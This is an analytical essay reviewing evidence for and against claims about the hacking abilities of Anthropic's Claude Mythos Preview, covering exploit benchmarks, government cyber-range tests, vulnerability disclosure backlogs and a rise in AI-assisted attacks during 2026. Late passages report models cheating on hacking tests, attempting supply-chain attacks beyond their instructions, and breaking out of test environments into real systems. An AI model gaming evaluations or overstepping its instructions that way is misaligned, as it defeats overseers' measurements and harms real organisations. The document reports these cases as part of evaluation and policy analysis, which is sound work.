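Anthropic had left the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer, out of the test. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, argued that this made the job much easier than a real attack, and that the result was a proof of concept rather than an immediate threat. He was right that the test was easier. As Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains, a single serious bug usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox, because an attacker also has to get past one or more sandboxes and the operating system's own defences. But Opus was tested on the same simplified target, so the missing sandbox doesn't explain why Mythos Preview did so much better.

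Two harder tests came out in May. For one of them, ExploitBench, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd used 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and left V8's own sandbox switched on. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine through 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the standard set-up, and only one other did so with a proprietary set-up, succeeding twice. In one case Mythos Preview succeeded with an approach that one of the benchmark's creators had discussed with another specialist and dismissed as too complex.

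This answers part of Marcus's objection, because the model was now beating a real defence. But it had still not taken over a whole computer, since controlling the engine is roughly like controlling one browser tab.

The other test, ExploitGym, came from a group of universities and research institutes led by Berkeley. It covers 898 flaws, all since fixed, in many programs, including the core of the Linux operating system, and its standard version turns off some protections. With two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Mythos Preview broke into another 69 targets through flaws other than the assigned ones, but the researchers did not count these.

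Anthropic also tested how quickly the model could exploit flaws that software makers had already announced and fixed. The flaws were in Firefox and Windows and dated from January and February, too recent for the models to have learned about them in training. Mythos Preview took hours to do work that had previously taken weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

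Anthropic ran its own models in all of these tests. ExploitBench checked its results against complete transcripts, which is a good safeguard, but anyone who distrusts Anthropic as much as Sacks does would want a test that someone else ran.

### AISI's simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which does not sell AI models, tested Mythos in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

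Each puzzle tests a few skills in isolation, but a real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network, and an attacker needs 32 steps to take it over completely. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

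The simulated company was easy to attack. Its network had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The attack also started inside the network, so the model did not have to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could, on its own, attack at least small, weakly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the test may also have understated the model's ability, because AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and performance was still improving when it reached the limit.

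AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had taken over the company network in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before, and the earlier version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in the office computers before reaching the industrial equipment.

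If two models each had a 45% chance of succeeding on any attempt, their totals over ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. So the rise from three successes to six isn't strong evidence of improvement by itself. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

AISI also estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. AISI could not say how far above, because it had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

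### Seven months ahead of trend

The best attempt to combine these results is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It merged about 15 hacking tests, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. At the old pace, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026 instead of April, though the interval runs from July 2026 to May 2027.

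Marcus thought the model was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors, and a model that arrives seven months early still fits a pattern of steady progress. But seven months is a lot of time to lose for people trying to repair old software before attackers get such a tool.

Epoch AI's index is only partly independent of Anthropic. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sets of tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and an Anthropic test on programs that manage cryptocurrency. Anthropic ran its own models on all of these except AISI's. The government results also show Mythos Preview ahead, so that finding doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, though the size of the lead partly does.

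On finding flaws, Epoch AI was much less certain. No public test was hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed each month. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, just as Anthropic's partners started using Mythos Preview. That looks like strong evidence, but the number of flaws an organisation finds depends on how much it spends as well as on how good its tools are:

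flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar

A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws. Organisations could have found that many with an older model by spending 3.6 times as much, provided each extra dollar was as productive as the last. Spending did rise sharply that spring, since Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million in credits and OpenAI had started a similar programme. Nobody has published figures that would show whether the rise came from a better model or from more spending.

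### What cheaper models could find

AISLE, a security start-up, tried to show that finding flaws did not require Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, took flaws from Anthropic's announcement and showed the relevant code to eight small, inexpensive models, most of them open-weight. All eight found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had presented as one of Mythos Preview's main successes. The cheapest model cost $0.11 per million tokens, less than 1/200 of Mythos Preview's input price.

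Fort made the task far easier than Anthropic had. He gave each model the faulty function by itself, with some explanation of where its data came from, while Mythos Preview had started with the source code of a whole program. In some tests his prompts also contained hints. He acknowledged this, and called his results an upper bound on what the small models could do alone. He argued that a well-designed search system would narrow down the code in much the same way before giving it to a model, which may be true, but his experiment did not test it.

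The small models did worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which is subtler. One reconstructed the full explanation and another came close. A third, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, labeled the OpenBSD code robust.

After Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower pointed out that one of the small models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then tested seven models on the repaired version and added the results to his article. The models wrongly flagged the code as vulnerable in 13 of 19 runs, and only one was right every time.

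That error rate would make most of these models useless for an unassisted search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them seriously flawed. A model that flags all ten and 68% of the safe functions produces about 6,800 reports, of which about one in 680 is real. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer mistakes than a function whose bug had just been fixed, and a good system can filter out many of them. But someone has to build that system, and Fort himself argues that it provides most of the value.

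AISLE sells such a system, so Fort has as clear a commercial interest as Anthropic, but he also has a record of real discoveries. His *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, from June, compared the two companies by the flaws that software projects had publicly credited to them. AISLE and Anthropic had three each in FreeBSD. In the April release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, AISLE had five and Anthropic had one, which AISLE had also reported. These discoveries are independently confirmed, but they don't show what each company spent or how widely it searched, and Anthropic had many findings it could not yet publish. Fort did not claim to match Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

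Others got good results from ordinary models too. According to Aspen Digital, the security engineer Niels Provos used Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the kind of findings Anthropic had announced. He ran them in a harness, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the security executive Phil Venables described companies that panicked because they could not get Mythos, then ran another model on their code and "freaked out anyway" because they found "a ton of vulnerabilities".

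Anthropic had more or less agreed from the start. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 had found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked, and they advised organisations without access to Mythos Preview to start searching with the models they had. So this evidence counts more against journalists who described finding flaws as a new ability than against Anthropic's technical account. It isn't reassuring, though, because if anyone can find serious flaws with a cheap model and a good harness, attackers can too.

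Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, made the most complete case that little had changed. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he wrote that in 2024 researchers had got GPT-4 to exploit 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-days. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on the CyberGym test and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, a difference Newport called "solid incremental progress".

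Newport was right that the ability to find flaws was not new, but CyberGym is a poor measure of the advance in exploit writing. A model only has to crash a program using a flaw that the test describes, which falls far short of taking control of the program. Models were also close to the top of the scale, where even a large improvement can add only a few points. Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to use and suspected that the highest achievable score in practice was below 95%. Mythos Preview failed 16.9% of the tests, about half of Opus's 33.4%.

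Newport also counted AISLE's experiment as two separate findings because the head of another AI company had repeated the result on social media. A reader corrected him in the comments. He advises discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone verifies them, which is sensible enough but applies equally to AISLE's claims.

### One flaw in curl

The sceptics' favourite example came from Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on more than 20 billion devices, from phones to cars. He was promised access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's programme for open-source projects but never received it, so someone else ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report.

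Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the Mythos report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, his team accepted one, which was of low severity. Three of the others were false positives and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs it did not class as security problems, with hardly any mistakes. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that it was much better at finding flaws than the tools he already had.

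Other AI scanners had led to between 200 and 300 corrections in curl in the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities, so few easy bugs were left to find. Stenberg himself noted that a weaker model that searched first would find more than a better model that came later. He added that curl was only one program and that Mythos might do much better on others.

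Curl's code still contained many vulnerabilities in May, and Mythos Preview's scan missed most of them. By Fort's count in June, the curl team had confirmed about a dozen more since the scan, and by November its total for 2026 had reached 81 from all sources. This makes it doubtful that, as Epoch AI inferred, the earlier tools had already found everything in curl that the model could have found. One scan can't show whether the model was incapable of finding the flaws it missed or hadn't searched for long enough.

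In November curl received a report from a newer Anthropic service that scans open-source software. Anthropic does not seem to disclose which model the service uses. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities and his team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were real bugs but not security flaws. He thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability, though his team had also become stricter about what it counted as one. The scanner itself had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so it exaggerated the number of vulnerabilities more than the danger.

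### Reports from Anthropic's partners

Mozilla's work with Anthropic using Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one version of Firefox. An early version of Mythos Preview then identified 271 vulnerabilities for a single later release, according to the Mozilla announcement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity.

Between those two releases, Mozilla also built its own harness, which could run test cases to check whether a suspected bug was real. It used the harness with Opus 4.6 to find an "impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Mozilla credited the improvement to both better models and the better harness. It said that replacing the model made the whole system more effective, but it did not compare the old and new models on the same budget, so it is unclear how much of the increase from 22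 to 271 was due to Mythos Preview.

Mozilla rates a bug high-severity by the type of crash it causes and generally doesn't try to build an exploit, so the 180 high-severity bugs can't be counted as 180 ways to take over a computer. Its records also showed that the model repeatedly tried one route out of the sandbox and failed, because Mozilla had already redesigned that part of Firefox. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen. The model's advantage was speed, since no team of such researchers could have found 271 bugs that quickly.

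Epoch AI also collected reports from other companies with early access. Palo Alto Networks said that advanced models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks, but this claim covered OpenAI's models as well as Mythos Preview. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, both found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit. This let them see which minor bugs needed urgent repair. Cloudflare also found few false positives. Amazon Web Services reported that the model was better than its predecessors and had suggested further improvements to code that Amazon had already tested heavily. All of these companies were Anthropic's partners, and their reports contain few numbers for comparison.

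XBOW, which tests its clients' security by attacking it, compared models directly in an evaluation involving ten of its experts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. This is probably the best evidence that the model was better at finding flaws. XBOW was less impressed by its judgement and cost, and wrote that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

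Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. The model's skill at writing exploits probably helped with both, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. These advantages could matter a lot to a team whose experts spend most of their time checking reports, even if the model found no more flaws than a cheaper one.

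### The comparison with GPT-5.5

On 30 April Sacks used the results of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-5.5, to argue that Mythos was not exceptional. He had a good case on the evidence then available, as the first row of the table shows, but the later rows favour Mythos Preview.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's company network, version of Mythos tested in April | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
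| AISI's company network, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| AISI's industrial control system, newer version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| AISI's six longest tasks, number solved every time | 6 | 5 |
| XBOW's vulnerability detection, approximate success rate | 92% | 88% |
| Epoch AI's index, months ahead of trend (90% interval) | 7 (3–13) | 3 (1–5) |

Epoch AI gave two reasons why the models had looked so similar. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had given its partners a stronger one. On many of the tests, the best models also scored so near the maximum that a better model could not score much higher. The measured gap widened after AISI tested the newer version and researchers released harder tests such as ExploitBench.

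So Sacks was right about the published scores but probably wrong about the models. However, the intervals in the last row overlap, and GPT-5.5 was clearly closer to Mythos Preview than any earlier model.

Even if the two models had been equal, that would have been a poor reason to worry less. It would have meant that Mythos was less special than Anthropic's publicity suggested, but also that a second company had the same dangerous ability within weeks, as both Anthropic and Sacks had expected.

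### Later models

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said in the spring that Mythos would probably look "quite dumb" within a year. Its immediate successor, Claude Mythos 5, was only modestly better. When the security company Irregular tested the models on complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold more widely, in 16.6%.

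In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. This was a new reason to be careful with such scores, because a model that reaches the goal by a shortcut may get credit for a skill it has not shown.

AISI then found a more serious problem when AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test. In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Such attacks tamper with software or services that the real target relies on. In October AISI examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. Anthropic's April warning was mostly about people misusing a model, whereas in these cases the models went beyond their instructions.

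Open-weight models matter most for Anthropic's forecast. Sacks had estimated that the Chinese ones were about six months behind. In the summer, AISI tested two of the best, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, so his estimate was about right. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In July, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it still trailed the leading American models.

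With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would have reached Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend. At their old pace, open-weight developers would need 11 to 14 months to match it, and so would catch up between March and June 2027. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models of this class would be widely available in six to 12 months, a window that began in late November.

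## Whether the attacks came, April to December 2026

The six months Sacks had allowed for catching up ended in early October. By then, software makers had issued patches at a record rate, as he had predicted, but open-source maintainers were falling further behind on the reports Anthropic sent them. In November and December, the British and American governments described AI-assisted attacks that had become more common since about the end of the summer.

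### What defenders found and fixed

Glasswing's partners searched mainly their own software. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that roughly 50 of them had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within about six weeks of the April launch. Outsiders can't easily check how many the partners have fixed, because a company can fix its own code without announcing it.

Some of this work appears in public records, including the spring's sharp rise in serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations. Epoch AI expected the count to keep growing, since a newly found flaw can take time to reach the public record. Higher spending may explain much of the rise. That matters for judging the model but not the defence, because an attacker can't use a repaired flaw, whichever tool found it.

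Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself. Its models flag possible flaws. For some of these, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the software's maintainers. Anthropic sends others straight to the maintainers without that check, sometimes at their request. The running totals on its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) cover all its Claude models, so they don't show how many of the flaws Mythos Preview found.

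The table compares the November totals with those from May, when the dashboard opened. Most of the May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The number of candidates comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
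|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in the 164 days between the two dates, or about three a day. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the existing reports. That estimate is somewhat high, because some reports are duplicates or describe bugs that maintainers may reasonably leave unfixed. But it also omits unreported flaws. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, and only 1,862 of their findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic said it lacked the capacity to report many of the others.

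Maintainers have to understand a flaw, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. Many were already sorting through a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down, according to an Anthropic report quoted on longform.social. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 most serious flaws Anthropic had reported by May.

In August, Anthropic responded with $35 million in credits for open-source security, part of it for patching widely used programs, The Next Web (2026) reported. It also plans to shorten its disclosure deadlines. People who find a flaw customarily wait 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to install it. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*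 (2026). A short deadline makes sense if attackers with similar models are likely to find the same flaw soon. But if a maintainer misses the deadline, publishing the details could alert attackers to a flaw that is still unpatched.

### The argument over the totals

Patrick Garrity, who tracks the project for VulnCheck, counts far fewer fixes. Anthropic keeps a ledger of individual findings alongside its dashboard. In November, Garrity found only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated his figure in the trade press.

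That figure is almost certainly too low. An earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), gave the dashboard's September total as 421 patched flaws, so by Anthropic's other count maintainers fixed 208 more over the two months, not 15. Garrity also searched public records and found 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates is also unfair, because maintainers can't be blamed for ignoring flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported to them.

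Still, a company that asks the public to trust its unpublished findings should have lists that agree with each other. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained in June that there was "something fishy about the data". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he found it odd that so few of the flaws had patches and objected to Anthropic withholding the details. The queues explain most of the low number of patches. Secrecy about unpatched flaws is normal, but it prevents outsiders from telling whether a patch is missing because the repair is slow or because the report was worthless.

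Garrity's best finding is that Claude rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. In April, by contrast, human reviewers had mostly agreed with Mythos Preview's ratings. Maintainers are probably better judges of what a flaw could do, since they know which parts of the code an attacker can reach.

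This weakens Anthropic's April claim but does not disprove it. In May The Hacker News put the number of high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects at 6,202. If maintainers agreed about the same proportion of those, roughly 3,500 would remain, which is still consistent with Anthropic's "thousands".

By November, Anthropic's public dashboard also listed named examples. One was a flaw in wolfSSL, a program that encrypts connections, that could have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a server's identity. Another, in the messaging program Rocket.Chat, let an attacker skip the login and become an administrator. Both flaws pass the test of what an attacker could have done before the repair.

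It is less certain whether attackers would have used such flaws. Garrity found evidence of real attacks through only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities and concluded that "the danger narrative isn't adding up". One of the two was in the publishing program Ghost and let someone without an account read its database.

The low rate of attack could partly be a sign of success, since defenders learned of these flaws first. The count also leaves out flaws that attackers found themselves and attacks that nobody noticed. But the low rate still counts against Anthropic's fear that attackers would exploit flaws that already have a patch. Hundreds of newly published flaws should have given attackers attractive targets, but so far they seem to have used very few of them.

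### How far the ability spread

Anthropic had forecast that other developers would soon have similar models, and that some might be careless with them. Careful developers did come close to matching Mythos. Epoch AI recorded that sceptics pointed to the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had not led to a catastrophe. Their argument was reasonable in the spring, but it became weaker when attacks increased in the autumn.

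From 6 October, Anthropic let security professionals apply for access to models with fewer restrictions, including Claude Mythos 5.1.

The most capable models had by then moved well past April's level. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations that AI progress had changed their risks (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). Two models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network AISI has built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). AISI had not planted a flaw in it for them to find. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and wanted organisations to connect less equipment to the internet and install patches within hours.

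Open-weight models, which matter most for Anthropic's forecast, would not match Mythos Preview until the spring of 2027 if they kept improving at their old pace. Defenders therefore probably had longer than the six months Sacks gave them. But his optimism depended on everyone in charge of a large code base finding and patching the old flaws in time. A month after the six months ended, maintainers of open-source programs had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

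The NCSC wrote in November that attackers were using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets a customer's software use a model online, and an illegal reseller passes that access to people the developer would turn away. A company that keeps its model's parameters private can refuse customers, but only if it knows who they are.

Criminals also tried to use Anthropic's own models. A September report listed on Anthropic's *Security* page describes attempts to use Claude for malicious purposes that the company had disrupted over the previous eight months. That month Anthropic introduced automated misuse monitoring that works even for business customers whose data it does not keep, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*.

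### From a quiet summer to the autumn attacks

The first five months went much as Sacks had hoped. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to the security news site The Record. In June, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform hacking within months. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in The Record article *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

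Martin was reporting a prediction by David Chismon, also of the NCSC, that the calm would not last. Chismon argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders because a mistake by an attacker's agent only wastes an attempt, while one by a defender's agent may shut down a hospital's computers. Fully automatic defence was not yet reliable enough to take that risk.

Two months later the agency had changed its account. In the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, Chismon and two colleagues reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that let an AI model carry out the steps of an attack, such as looking for weaknesses and trying them one after another. Security testers originally built them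 to attack clients' systems with permission.

The agency worried most about the Artex framework, whose history is in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a short digest of security news. Artex appeared in July as a free, open-source testing tool, and criminals were misusing it by August. It disappeared from the software-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Between June and late November, a search found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, 90% of which first turned up after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. Even so, the episode shows that withdrawing a program helps little once people have copied it, and the same is true of an open-weight model.

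Attackers compromised the European Commission in October, reportedly using a tool called Artex, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The FBI issued an alert about Artex on 13 November and said that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning that attackers had been running AI-assisted campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI calls the campaigns "SI-enabled", short for super intelligence, because a Trump administration executive order requires that term for AI. The term does not describe how capable the attackers' models were.

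The FBI published 102 internet addresses connected with the activity and saw a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). People still chose the targets and supervised the work. The bureau named no attackers or victims and gave no number of incidents. That week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure.

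### How large the increase was

None of these agencies put a figure on the rise in AI-assisted attacks. Such a rise could occur without an increase in total attacks if criminals who used to work by hand switched to Artex. Investigators who have just received an alert about Artex are also likely to recognise it more often, especially since the NCSC found the frameworks noisy, meaning that they leave many traces and are easy to detect.

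The best sign that the total number of attacks rose comes from the companies that clean up after them. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 1 December 2026) reported that some of these companies no longer had the capacity to take new customers, and that they blamed AI. Other companies disagreed. Security companies have an interest in saying they are overwhelmed, though they lose revenue when they turn customers away.

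The technology outages of November are much weaker evidence. They disrupted Microsoft's services and several federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, and their timing made them look to some people like the disaster Anthropic had warned about. Officials attributed most of them to technical problems. The Department of Agriculture, a partial exception, reported a cybersecurity incident, but that doesn't link the other outages to an attacker.

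AI may have contributed to such failures indirectly. According to EconoTimes, Jeremie Harris, the chief executive of Gladstone AI, said that AI was speeding up both the discovery of flaws and the repairs, and that hasty repairs can themselves cause disruption. If that happened in November, the damage came from the rush to patch that Anthropic, Sacks and the NCSC had all encouraged. That would be a reason to test patches before installing them everywhere, which is hard to combine with the NCSC's advice to install them within hours.

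### Whether this was the harm Anthropic described

In April Anthropic wrote that, without safeguards, AI's new abilities could make attacks "much more frequent and destructive". The autumn provides fair evidence that attacks became more frequent, but much less that they became more destructive, because the agencies' warnings describe speed, scale and persistence and contain no estimate of the damage.

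The attacks also differed from those Anthropic had emphasised, which would exploit unknown flaws in major software. The NCSC wrote in November that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Its examples were an unprotected API and a forgotten key, a password-like code that gives a program access to a system. Such mistakes might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can now find them in minutes. The agency added that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

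The autumn's attacks support the sceptics on one point. Palihapitiya had argued on the podcast that capable hackers did not need Mythos, and the attackers seem to have managed with cheap models and a free testing tool. Withholding Mythos Preview could not have prevented such attacks. But "preventable" describes the victims as much as the threat. Organisations have left keys exposed for decades, and attackers often failed to find them because searching took too long. If a machine can search very quickly, the same carelessness becomes more dangerous, even without a new kind of attack. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, explained the growing threat in this way.

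It also limits what the autumn can reveal about Project Glasswing. A patch for a 27-year-old bug does nothing about an exposed key. Because most of the attacks did not depend on flaws of the kind that Glasswing repaired, they would probably have happened with or without it. The repairs may have prevented other attacks, which left no trace. The difficulty is easy to see if one writes

successful attacks = attempts × share that succeed

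Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI triples the number of attempted attacks and repairs halve the share that succeed. Successful attacks then rise by 50%. They would also rise by 50% if attempts grew by half and the repairs achieved nothing. Someone who counts only successful attacks therefore can't tell how much the threat grew or whether the repairs helped. Investigators would also need to know how many attempts failed.

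The evidence also doesn't show which models the attackers used. Martin's report on the NCSC's findings names Artex and five other frameworks, but no models. A framework can run on different models, so traces of Artex on a victim's network don't reveal whether the model behind it was Chinese or American, open or closed. Harris also doubted that investigators would always have enough evidence to identify the people behind an individual attack.

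The NCSC's description suggests that the attackers likely used mostly open-weight models, which were probably weaker than Mythos Preview. If so, the main part of Anthropic's forecast, about what happens when careless or hostile people get a model of that class, has not yet been tested. One could read the autumn as an early sign of what stronger models will do, since even weaker ones caused a noticeable rise. One could also conclude that simple methods work well enough that attackers will have little use for elaborate exploits. The few attacks through flaws that Claude discovered fit the second view slightly better, but they date from before models of that class were freely available.

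Tests of AI models' hacking skill were themselves a small source of danger in 2026, one that Anthropic had hardly mentioned in its April warning. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems while their developers or outside testers were evaluating them. Anthropic disclosed three such cases on 30 July, in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment. No criminals were involved in these incidents, and most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

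Sacks's condition was that the threats should materialise, and by December they partly had. Defenders had found thousands of serious flaws, other companies had models with similar skills, and attackers were using AI more often than in the spring. The severe consequences for economies and national security that Anthropic had said were possible are harder to find in the agencies' accounts. In November, the NCSC still placed the worst attacks in the future, saying in *Cyber chief* (2026) that AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure would come within two years.

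## Whether Anthropic's credibility suffered

Sacks predicted that Anthropic would have a credibility problem if the threats did not materialise. By December they had partly materialised, but Anthropic had a credibility problem anyway. Many of its critics distrusted the company but did not think the danger was imaginary.

People who doubt a warning may act differently from people who distrust whoever gives it. The farmers in the story stopped believing there was a wolf, so they stayed at home. If they had believed in the wolf but distrusted the boy, they might have taken the sheep away from him.

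### Officials and companies in the spring

US officials acted on the April warning. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes ten weeks of close work with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and national security agencies. This work began about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. During those ten weeks, the government prepared an executive order on advanced AI and security. The order, dated 2 June, set up an interagency clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, among other measures. The Treasury's involvement suggests that officials were worried about banks, since it is not an obvious partner for an AI company.

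The White House was less settled on whether the government should check models before their release. In May Sacks, Zuckerberg and Musk had pushed against an order on voluntary testing, which Anthropic favoured. That dispute was about how to deal with the hacking threat, which Sacks had called real a month earlier. He could still believe that and think government testing was a bad remedy.

Large companies put their own engineers to work on Project Glasswing, but joining did not require much faith in Anthropic, which was offering partners credits to use a powerful model. The companies Phil Venables described are better evidence that businesses took Anthropic's warning seriously. They could not get Mythos, so they searched their code with other models, which they had no reason to do if they thought the warning was a sales pitch.

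### The release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, 63 days after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the company had at first considered such a model too dangerous to release.

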